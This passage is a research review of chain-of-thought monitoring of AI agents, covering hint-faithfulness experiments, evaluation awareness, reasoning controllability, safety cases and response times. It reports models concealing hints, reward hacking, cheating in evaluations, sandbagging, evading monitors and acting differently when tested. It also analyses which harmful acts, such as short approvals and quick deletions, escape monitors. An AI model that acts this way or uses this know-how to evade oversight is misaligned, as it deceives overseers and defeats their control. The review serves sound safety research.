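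Their results fit those of Boppana and colleagues fairly well. An early answer is readable when the task takes little serial computation, as choosing whether to call a tool usually does.

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found a different pattern when it tried to predict when Qwen3-4B, one of the models in the steering experiment, would call a tool it didn't need. It measured average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector and close to the share of positive cases for one that guesses. The score was only 0.083 at the end of the prompt but 0.676 at the end of the reasoning, so this kind of mistake mostly took shape while the model was reasoning.

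The difference is most likely due to the choice of cases. Most requests in the steering experiment clearly did or didn't need a tool, and a probe can get a high score by sorting those correctly. Unneeded calls are exceptions, in which the model calls a tool even though the request doesn't need one. Developers who monitor agents care most about such exceptions, and a high average score for predicting tool calls is weak evidence that a probe can predict them.

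### Why a leaning is not yet a decision

A probe that predicts a model's final choice detects a leaning, which later reasoning text can still overturn. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's top prediction was at first the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence in that answer reached 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38 the model noticed that the question specified Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. Anyone who stopped monitoring at 90% would have mistaken the Python 2 answer for the model's final choice.

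The text affected the outcome in that case, and Boppana and colleagues found that such turning points were not merely performative. Steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization were about twice as common when its confidence was not high throughout as when it was. But they could not show that these steps regularly came before or after a change in the probe's reading.

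In the tool experiment, the probe's readings at the start and end of the text agreed in just over 80% of cases and differed in almost a fifth. The dip in between could reflect a period of doubt or a fault in the probe. Boppana and colleagues found that simple linear probes did little better than chance in the middle of long texts, because no single token reliably carries the answer. They had to use a probe that combines information from many tokens.

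Rerunning the agent is a more direct test. Suppose a probe gives the invoice edit a probability of 80% before the agent writes anything, and developers run the agent 100 times from the same prompt. The activations before the first token are identical each time. If the agent edits the test in all 100 runs, the choice was probably settled before the writing began. If it edits the test in 80 runs and repairs the program in 20, the difference must have arisen during the writing, because the runs were identical until then.

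Even if the agent edits the test 100 times out of 100, the reasoning text might still be necessary, because the agent could be reasoning its way to the edit every time. Developers could check by turning the reasoning off, or by replacing its first few sentences with the opening of a text that led to an honest repair. If the agent still edits the test, the written reasoning had little effect on the choice. If it follows the new opening and repairs the program, the agent did lean toward the edit early on, but only weakly.

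Long agent runs, which none of these experiments studied, add a further complication. By the fiftieth round, the prompt contains everything the agent wrote in the first 49. A probe might predict the fiftieth round's call with near certainty before that round's text begins, simply because the agent decided on the call in round 48 and wrote down why.

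## Influences on an action that the reasoning text leaves out

An agent's reasoning can shape its next tool call but omit the deciding influence, such as the user's remark about the release in the invoice example. Researchers have mostly studied such omissions with exam questions, because they can add an influence to the question and then check whether it appears in the reasoning.

### The hint experiment

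Experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to the hinted option, they treat the hint as the cause and check whether the reasoning text acknowledges it. If a model switches on 100 of 500 questions and acknowledges the hint in its reasoning on 40 of those 100, its acknowledgement rate is 40%. The rate excludes the 400 questions on which the model didn't switch.

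*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) made this design well known. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Later experiments have produced quite different results.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models. Hints in the text of the question changed the answer 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this difference, and the rate also varied with the kind of hint.

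| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags around the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

The models' reasoning most often mentioned the hints that look most like misconduct, which is encouraging for monitoring. But those hints were also very explicit, and a shortcut that an agent finds on its own usually isn't labelled as unauthorized.

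In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints it followed, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that the judge, another language model, used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition can change the rate considerably. When the hint was a professor's view, Young's main judge classified the argument as depending on the hint in 53.9% of cases, while a looser method that first searched for phrases such as "professor believes" gave 97.3%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often as if the professor's view had not determined their answer.

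A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite pattern in OpenAI's "Health Queries: Patient Opinion" test. The planted influence shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning, even when long, gave what looked like an independent justification. Its final answers cited the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A monitor that reads both the reasoning and the final answer is therefore safer than one that reads either alone.

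Most of these experiments use wrong hints, which may make models look more open about what influences them than they are. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A plausible reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives the model something to write about. An agent's shortcut usually works, so it is more like a helpful hint.

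### The newest replication

A model may also switch to the hinted answer by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for its reasoning text to mention. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, correct for this in tests of eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They use only questions that the model can usually answer without help. They measure how often it gives the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, then subtract how often it picks that answer when there is no hint. A model with rates of 40% and 2% would score 0.38.

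All eleven models scored above zero when the hint simply stated an answer, from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI normally gives outsiders only a summary of its models' reasoning, so part of GPT-5.5's score may reflect what the summary left out.

How often a model followed hints poorly predicted how often it concealed them. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but was about average at acknowledging them. GPT-5.5 followed a moderate number and concealed the largest share. A developer who trains a model to resist hints therefore can't assume that it will acknowledge a larger share of the ones it still follows.

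### Shortcuts that models learn in training

Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a trick instead of doing the task. They trained models with reinforcement learning on tasks where using a hint would earn the reward. The models learned to rely on the hints but mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

Jia and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, while the rate at which it mentioned them stayed low and unstable. This isn't surprising, because the reward depended on the answer, and the model could be rewarded for copying a hint without mentioning it. Four changes to the training method all raised the mention rate substantially, so reinforcement learning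 doesn't inevitably keep it low.

Dhoot and colleagues tested one open model, OLMo-3, at successive stages of its training. After it had learned to imitate example answers, it followed hints on 19% of questions and concealed this in 43% of those cases. It often described giving in to the hint, as in "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed hints on 15% of questions but concealed this in 57% of those cases, often by constructing an argument for the hinted answer and presenting it as its own. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 10% and 51%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that concealed hint-following fell from about 8% of all questions after the first stage to 5% after the last, even though the model concealed a larger share of the cases in which it followed a hint.

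Agents take shortcuts in realistic tasks too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests where agents had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. The rules limited which systems the agents could attack and how. Every model AISI analysed tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody told them to, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the task.

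The models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely produced any reasoning for the action, because it decides when to think in writing. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

AISI notes that some models may have misunderstood the rules, and a model that treats web search as permitted has no reason to discuss it in its reasoning. A monitor needs to detect the forbidden search whether or not the omission was deliberate, but it will often miss the search if it reads only the reasoning text.

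Even when the reasoning text mentions what the model is doing, its wording can weaken the evidence. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workarounds as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described its own as ways around the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but Astra's wording made the workarounds harder for the monitor to recognize.

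### When using the hint takes work

The main reply to Chen and colleagues is that their hints were too easy. A model that reads the answer in a data tag doesn't need to write anything to use it. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. This is evidence that the reasoning text can be monitored, not that it is faithful, because the text only has to show the model working out the clue.

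Dhoot and colleagues tested the same idea with hints that models have to decode, repeating a 2025 experiment by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues on Gemini models. One hint gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on. The model has to convert the letters to 23 and 3, add them to get 26 and take the remainder after dividing by 4, which is 2, or option C.

For most models, silent use of these hints fell to roughly the rate expected by chance. GPT-5.5's score dropped from 0.38 to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints but almost always showed its working. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 0.17, although it received a different kind of hint from the others. The experiment can't show whether silent use fell because models can't decode the hints silently or because they become less willing to use a hint once they have to spell out what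 they are doing.

These results show that monitoring can still work for influences that a model has to work out in writing. But models differ in how much they can work out without writing. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much less accurately models decoded hints when they had to answer immediately. With hints based on multiplying large numbers, GPT-5.5 lost 44 to 56 percentage points and Opus 4.8 lost at most 12. A 2026 model may therefore not need to write out its reasoning to decode a clue that the 2025 models METR tested would have had to work out in writing.

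Models often wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. For every combination of model and hint type, they followed the hint without mentioning it in at most 30% of cases. This makes the text more useful to a monitor than it would be if models wrote out only what they had to, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that such a habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

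The reply offers little reassurance about simple influences. The agent in the invoice example would probably have to write down some of its work to find a well-hidden way to corrupt the total, but the remark about the release could nudge it towards the quicker fix without any such work.

### Suspicion of being tested

For agents, the most important simple influence is probably the suspicion that they are being evaluated, because it can distort developers' evidence about whether a model is safe. Suppose our coding agent notices that the user is named "Test User" and the project folder "eval_env". It concludes that someone is checking its honesty, so it repairs the program. With a real customer, it would have altered the test instead. If its reasoning text mentions only the rounding error, developers will wrongly conclude that the agent is honest.

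Many models do write that they suspect they are being evaluated. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1 to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names such as "grader.py". Figures from late 2026 are often much higher.

| Setting | Model | Runs with written suspicion |
|---|---|---|
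| AISI, test before release | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 96% |
| Apollo Research, "max" effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Apollo Research, "xhigh" effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research, "xhigh" effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| OpenAI, replayed coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI, original coding tasks | Several models | 0.76% |

The first figure comes from 凤凰网's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It covers every run in which Mythos considered whether it was in a test, which may include runs where it decided it wasn't. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, counted runs in which the model expressed awareness of a test, so the rates can't be compared directly. The artificial scenarios also probably gave the models more reason for suspicion than ordinary coding tasks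 would.

The lower rates come from an experiment in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex. Sol and Astra each produced a new final turn, and another language model simulated the results of their tool calls. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing but not perfect, and some of the suspicion was justified.

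Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol in this experiment. To check whether this was because Astra noticed the test more often, OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had written down a suspicion, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. Written suspicion therefore doesn't explain the difference, but OpenAI could only remove the cases that its monitor found in the text. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

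A model's suspicion that its situation is artificial may improve its behaviour or worsen it. Hobbhahn reports that removing awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. But AISI points to earlier security incidents in which models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, and then took actions outside their permitted scope. A model may behave better if it thinks it is being judged, but worse if it thinks nothing it damages is real. Its reasoning could include the words "this may be a simulation" in either case.

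### Suspicion that models do not write down

*Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives Claude Mythos as a recent example of a model that behaved as if it knew it was being tested, with no trace of this in its chain of thought. An unstated suspicion may shape the reasoning, for instance by making the agent dwell on the user's interests, or it may affect the tool call directly. A careful reader of the reasoning might notice something odd in the first case but would find nothing in the second.

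Researchers look in a model's activations for signs that it suspects a test but hasn't written so. They can train a probe to recognize this suspicion or use a tool such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which put the contents of activations into words. Either method can be wrong, so researchers need further evidence that the model suspects a test and that the suspicion affects what it does.

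To check a detector meant to pick up a model's suspicion that it is being tested, researchers can start by running it on ordinary use. Coding agents often work with software tests, so a detector that responds to any mention of testing will raise many false alarms. If it flags suspicion in 30% of safety tests and 25% of ordinary coding sessions, either the model is suspicious almost as often in ordinary coding as in safety tests, or the detector is responding to something else.

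Steering, which Esakkiraja and colleagues used on tool calls, is a stronger check. Researchers subtract the direction for suspicion from the activations while the agent works and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose an agent alters the invoice test in 5% of runs during a safety evaluation. If the rate rises to 20% when researchers subtract the suspicion direction, but only to 6% when they subtract an unrelated direction of the same size, suspicion was probably making the agent alter the test less often. The direction could also contain something else, such as general caution, so researchers would want the same result with directions derived from different examples.

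This kind of check requires access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators often lack. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need this access to deal with models that recognize a test without verbalizing it, and notes that testers used steering in the alignment evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Without access to activations, an evaluator can report how often a model wrote about being in a test, but cannot tell whether it also suspected a test in the remaining runs.

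Researchers can also give a model a harmless habit that reveals what it believes. For example, they can train it to add type hints to its code only when it thinks it is in a test. Type hints are labels that state what kind of data a variable holds. If the model adds them in 80 of 100 runs but its reasoning mentions a test in only 50 of those 80, it recognized the test in the other 30 without saying so. This count depends on how reliably the model has learned the habit, and the extra training may change how the model writes about tests.

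### Whether a model can leave things out on request

The hint experiments don't instruct the model to leave anything out of its reasoning. CoT controllability, by contrast, measures whether a model can follow instructions about its reasoning text. A model that can do this may also be able to omit an incriminating thought when it has a reason to.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tests whether models can control their reasoning text when instructed to. Its more than 13,000 tasks combine an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words, write only in lowercase or add a given word to every sentence. The share of texts that complied was between 0.1% and 15.4% for the 13 models tested. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then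 continued to break it. Telling them that their reasoning was being monitored raised compliance only slightly.

Models also had less control when they reasoned for longer. Length alone can explain much of this. If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake in each sentence, it will write 50 sentences without one about 61% of the time, 200 sentences 13% of the time and 500 sentences less than 1% of the time. A model could therefore appear more controllable just because it writes less, so a fair comparison has to use texts of similar length.

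Among texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra still complied with the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. OpenAI's November study links rising controllability to reinforcement learning and training on model-written text.

In one example, Astra combined this ability with answering silently. Astra and Sol were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Sol's reasoning named William Clark, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, but the model still answered correctly because it only had to recall a name. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a harder task requires inside unrelated text.

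According to 凤凰网, AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but still struggled to do so when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. An agent on a long task may therefore reveal something that it could have left out of a single short text.

Astra's score of 60.9% measures its ability, not its tendency. AISI's figures also come only from tests with explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in real use. OpenAI calls obedience to a user's instructions a proxy for what a misaligned model might do.

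A model with little control over its reasoning text can still leave out what influenced its actions. GPT-5.5 had almost no control over its reasoning in OpenAI's test, yet it concealed more of the hints it followed than any other model in the experiment by Dhoot and colleagues. This is possible because controlling the text requires following an instruction throughout, while leaving out an influence only requires not mentioning it.

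## The argument that dangerous actions must leave traces in the reasoning

A model can leave out a hint or a deadline because it needs little or no working to act on either. Sabotaging a company's security systems would take far more thought, and a model may be unable to do that much thinking without writing some of it down. If so, a monitor could miss many small omissions and still catch the acts that matter most. The argument has four premises:

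1. Causing serious harm takes more reasoning than the model can do without writing.
2. The written part will show the harmful aim.
3. A monitor can understand the text.
4. The monitor will catch the plan in time.

Korbak and colleagues gave the best-known version of this argument in 2025. They thought many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself to outside servers, would involve planning and avoiding detection. Doing this takes working memory, and when the chain of steps is long enough, a transformer has to use the tokens it writes as that memory. People can usually understand these tokens because the model learned from human text.

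The researchers acknowledged that even on a hard task, the written reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden. They also left open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning.

### Schulz's two-part safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument, which Schulz illustrates with the example of building a bioweapon. Developers can argue that the model can't build one (inability), that supervision would stop it (control), that it could build one but reliably wouldn't (trustworthiness), or that another AI system they trust rates it as safe (deference). Schulz lists them from easiest to hardest to establish.

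Developers have mostly relied on the argument that their models are unable to cause serious harm, but the models are becoming too capable for that. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company can hardly argue that such a model is unable to carry out a serious cyberattack.

Schulz proposes applying the inability argument to a version of the model that cannot write out its reasoning. Suppose developers fear that an agent will copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, to an outside server. In the safety case, they first show that the agent can't do this without its chain of thought. They then show that a monitor will flag any reasoning that would enable the agent to do it. If both claims hold, the agent can't copy its weights without being flagged.

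Developers need such a pair of claims for each kind of catastrophe. Schulz says that if a model could cause one without any reasoning that a monitor can read, developers need a separate safety case that doesn't rely on the chain of thought.

The second part can support either a control argument or a trustworthiness argument. For a control argument, the monitor has to work while the model is in wide use. The model then produces more reasoning than people can read, so another AI system has to understand it. For a trustworthiness argument, developers test the model before release and look for signs of bad intentions in its reasoning, and people can read more of it. But a model that suspects it is being tested, and doesn't write this in its reasoning, may behave well only until its release. This makes the trustworthiness argument less convincing for recent models.

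OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, recommends requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though the company calls that an aspiration. In November, OpenAI described monitorability as a "core pillar" of its safety cases, so it matters a great deal whether the premises of this argument hold.

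### Harmful acts that take little thought

Some harmful acts need almost no reasoning. Suppose an agent reviews changes to a company's software, and one change would switch off the log of who has read customer data. The agent can let it through with the single word "approve". A model can also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge by picking answers it knows are wrong, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI ran tests in which it told Astra to underperform without getting caught, and concluded that it probably couldn't detect sandbagging reliably.

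The damage from such acts depends mainly on what the agent has permission to do. An agent that writes "approve" does little harm if a person checks the change again, but it may expose millions of customers if its decision is final. Korbak and colleagues expected this problem to grow as trusting AI systems with high-stakes tasks becomes routine. Models are getting better at reasoning silently, but the first premise can weaken even without that improvement.

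The reviewer has to recognize what the change does before it can decide to let it through. If that means tracing the log through a dozen files, the tracing will probably appear in its written reasoning, and an approval right after it would look odd. But if the reviewer recognizes the problem at a glance, it doesn't have to write anything.

A model may also be able to split a long plan into short steps and get the facts it needs for each step from earlier tool results. An agent looking for a way to get files out of a company could check the network settings in one round and test a connection in the next. The agent's actions would still leave a record of the plan, but each step may look routine.

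The agent would have to choose every step well without working it out in writing. If it has a 90% chance of choosing each step well and a single bad choice ruins the plan, a 20-step plan succeeds about 12% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, but a mistake may also set off an alarm.

### Evidence from hard mathematics

The main reply to these objections is that current models still seem unable to do long hidden work. OpenAI tested this by giving Astra hard mathematics problems to solve secretly while it did a software engineering task. The problems take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it couldn't do them in its activations alone. Astra solved them, but a monitor that read Astra's reasoning and actions always detected the mathematics.

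OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't do complex harmful reasoning without its monitors noticing, if that reasoning would normally require a chain of thought. The company thinks the risk that Astra evades monitoring may be "largely bounded" to harmful tasks that don't need a chain of thought.

The result is good evidence that Astra can't do thousands of tokens' worth of mathematics in secret. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a software project. An agent that plants a fault in a program reasons about files, functions and tests, just like an agent that repairs one, so it would be much harder for the monitor to tell them apart.

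GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model in the comparison, also failed to get past the monitor. But Sol almost always failed some of the problems when they were side tasks, although it usually solved them on their own. Astra could do the main task and the side task at once. Sol's limited ability therefore gave developers some protection, whereas they depended on the monitor to catch Astra.

AISI found a similar pattern with a monitor that read only the agents' actions. The monitor caught nearly all the sandbox escapes that required the most complex operations, according to 凤凰网. AISI concluded that monitoring remains useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

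### Testing a model with its reasoning text blocked

Developers can test the first premise. They already run dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure how well a model does on tasks related to cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar threats. Schulz proposes running the same evaluations with the chain of thought blocked and measuring the best performance the model can reach. If a model completes a dangerous task in 60% of attempts with written reasoning and 1% without, it needs the written reasoning for nearly all of its successes, and a monitor that reads that reasoning has a good chance of catching the attempt.

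Such a test can go wrong in two ways. In one, which Schulz calls overshooting, the model scores too high because it reasons outside its chain of thought. Even with the chain of thought switched off, the model can work through the problem in its answer to the user or in code comments. To guard against this, developers can limit the answer to a few tokens, ask for code without comments or use multiple-choice questions that allow only a single letter.

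These limits are hard to apply to agents, which need many rounds and long tool calls to do anything dangerous. An agent could save its intermediate results in a file and read them back later. Whether developers should block this during testing depends on the monitor they plan to use. If the monitor reads only the chain of thought, it would miss notes in a file, so the test should allow them. If the monitor also reads tool calls, the test can block the notes, since the monitor might notice them in real use.

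Schulz calls the other error undershooting, where developers fail to draw out everything the model can do without writing. This is more dangerous than overshooting, which makes developers too cautious, because it can convince them that a model can't do harm without written reasoning when it can. They can reduce the risk by adding filler tokens. Schulz suggests going further and training a copy of the model to do the dangerous tasks with filler in place of its reasoning.

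He also proposes having the model solve the tasks with written reasoning, then training a copy on only the questions and answers. If the copy still can't answer directly, the task probably requires written reasoning. If it learns to, the original model may have been closer to solving the task without written reasoning than its score suggested.

Developers need an upper limit on what a model can do before they can claim that it is unable to do something, and ordinary evaluations don't provide one. OpenAI describes its own evaluations as a lower bound, because different software, longer runs or further training could bring out abilities that the tests missed.

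A model could also deliberately underperform. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A model that knows the right answer needs little reasoning to pick a wrong one. Developers who rely on the first premise therefore need a test whose results a model could distort through short, unverbalized choices, which the premise doesn't cover.

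Schulz proposed training the model on correct solutions before testing it. He knew of no evidence that models could keep hiding an ability during such training, but nobody had confirmed that they couldn't. Mowshowitz suggested checking whether a model's results are consistent across many tests. If it fails simple questions about a subject but solves problems that require the same knowledge, it probably held back on the questions.

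In its published tests of Astra, AISI used competition mathematics, not dangerous tasks, to measure what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. It did not directly check whether Astra evades monitors. So a developer who wants to argue that Astra can't do something dangerous silently has to estimate this from its results on mathematics and similar benchmarks.

### Notes that don't reveal the aim

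A model may need to write a lot to complete a task without needing to write anything incriminating. Mowshowitz makes this point with the example of a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary can't write about the uprising, but can still use the notebook for train timetables and the price of eggs. Mowshowitz therefore rejects OpenAI's conclusion that the risk is largely limited to tasks that don't need a chain of thought.

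An agent trying to weaken a payment system might write pages of accurate notes on which module calculates refunds, which tests cover it and which cases no test covers. An honest agent would need the same notes to repair the module. The harmful agent only has to leave out its decision to plant a fault in an untested case instead of adding a test, and that decision takes very little reasoning once the notes exist.

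This objection also undermines the second part of Schulz's safety case. In the first part, developers can show that an agent cannot plant a working fault without its reasoning text. But that text may still contain nothing for the monitor to flag, because reasoning can be necessary for an act without giving any clue to the act's purpose. This possibility is consistent with Anwar and colleagues' limit on what a monitor can learn from the text.

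Some evidence for this comes from tests in which nobody told the model to hide anything. In OpenAI's "Destructive Actions" test, as in its test with patients' opinions, even Astra's long texts gave what looked like an independent justification. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. A monitor that gives such a justification too much weight may do worse than if the agent had written nothing.

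The best reply is that an agent can't keep its aim separate from its reasoning for long, because plans go wrong. If a colleague adds a test for the case that the agent wanted to use, the agent has to find another and judge each candidate by how well it serves the hidden aim. It would have to make all of these comparisons in its activations, or write something that an honest agent would have no reason to write. In one test where OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, Astra tended to give itself away more often when it reasoned for longer.

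A monitor can also check whether the notes are relevant to the task. An agent correcting an invoice total has no obvious reason to find out when the company makes its backups. The monitor in the mathematics test needed only this kind of check, because its job was to detect irrelevant work. The check should work against harmful plans that have little to do with the agent's assignment. It won't work well against the agent in the payment system, because everything in that agent's notes is relevant to the repair.

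### Reading compressed text

The third premise mostly holds for now. OpenAI reports that AISI examined Astra's raw reasoning text before the model's release and could generally understand it. But Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5, and more of its phrases have no clear meaning. AISI expects that some of these phrases, but not all, would make sense to a reader with the right context, such as the categories in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules.

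AISI analysed single responses, but it has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning may become less legible in the later rounds of a long task. Dangerous plans would probably take many rounds, so the reasoning may be hardest to read where the argument most depends on it.

Schulz distinguishes three ways reasoning text can become unreadable, based on whether readers can tell that there is something they don't understand and whether they would understand it if the model's explanation were as clear as possible.

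| Form | Readers notice a problem | A clear explanation would help |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic drift: the model develops its own language | Yes | Yes |
| Steganography: ordinary text carries a hidden second meaning | No | Possibly |
| Alien reasoning: the model uses concepts that people lack | Usually | No |

Astra's compressed style is closest to an early stage of linguistic drift, which is the easiest of these to deal with. A reviewer can see that a phrase is unclear and look more closely. Developers can also track how many such phrases each new model produces. Steganography would be much worse because reviewers would not know they had missed anything, but OpenAI has found no evidence of it in Astra.

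Reasoning tokens cost money, so developers have a reason to shorten the text, which Schulz expects to encourage drift. Training also discourages drift, because developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its earlier way of writing, and its final answers still have to make sense to users. However, the penalty mainly affects which words the model uses, so a model could keep its ordinary vocabulary and still change what the words mean.

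Another AI system might learn to read shorthand that people can't. Developers would then have to trust its translation, so their safety case would become a deference argument, which Schulz considers the hardest kind to make.

### The time between a flag and a stop

Monitoring prevents harm only if a detection triggers a response. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes two possible responses, an automatic safeguard and a review by a person. Monitoring also requires access to the reasoning text, and outside users sometimes don't receive even a summary of it.

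OpenAI's internal monitoring system gives each problem a priority, and only the highest priority pages the security team. Lower-priority problems wait longer, so the monitor can correctly flag an agent and still fail to stop it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring in tests, Astra's sabotage sometimes did not trigger the highest priority.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically.

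The 35 seconds start with the instruction, not with the harmful act. If the monitor takes one minute to flag an agent and a member of the security team takes five minutes to decide, the agent has just over six and a half minutes to act. Copying a terabyte of data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, so the team would stop the agent after about 5% of the data had left. But deleting a database may take less than a second, in which case the team would be too late.

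Harmful acts that are quick to carry out often require little thought. When a model deletes something without verbalizing the decision, the first and fourth premises fail. A monitor that checks risky calls before they run avoids the delay, but it has no reasoning text to examine.

### Which actions the argument still covers

The argument is strongest for harmful work that is long, difficult and unrelated to the agent's assigned task. For other harmful work, at least one of the argument's premises is doubtful.

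| Type of action | Example | Does the argument cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long, difficult work unrelated to the task | Developing an attack on an outside system during a routine repair | Yes, if the monitor reads the full trajectory and someone acts in time |
| Long, difficult work that resembles the task | Planting a fault in the module that the agent is repairing | Partly: the work appears in the text, but the aim may not |
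| A long plan made of simple steps | Moving files out of a company over many rounds | Partly: the evidence may be in the actions instead of the text |
| A short choice | Approving a bad change or underperforming on a test | No |
| A quick, irreversible act | Deleting a database | No, unless a safeguard blocks the call |

Current evidence is strongest for the first row, because of the mathematics test. But developers can't assume that the first row will cover the same acts next year. As models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning, work that now belongs in that row will become a short choice. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. By December, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* reported that many of the properties it tracks were weakening, some faster than the institute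 had expected.

Developers can influence the last two rows more than they can influence how much a model can work out silently, because an agent can do serious harm with a short choice only if someone has given it the power to. A company can require a second approval for changes to its security logs, or withhold the right to delete a database. An agent trying to cause the same damage must then find a way around the restriction, which takes more reasoning and gives a monitor more to read.

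## What monitors of text and actions miss when the reasoning is absent

When an agent makes a harmful choice without writing about it, a monitor can judge only the action. Sometimes that is enough, because any reviewer would notice a log entry showing that an agent deleted a customer database. But an agent that deliberately picks a wrong answer leaves the same record as one that picks it by mistake.

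### How OpenAI scores a monitor

Much of the evidence on what monitors catch comes from a test suite that Guan and colleagues published in December 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In each evaluation, an agent does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the agent did.

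The evaluations fall into three groups, depending on how the researchers know the right answer to that question. In intervention evaluations, researchers change one thing about the task and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. For example, an agent suggests a diagnosis from a patient's records, and one version of the records includes the patient's own theory. If the theory changes the diagnosis, the monitor should be able to tell that the theory influenced the agent.

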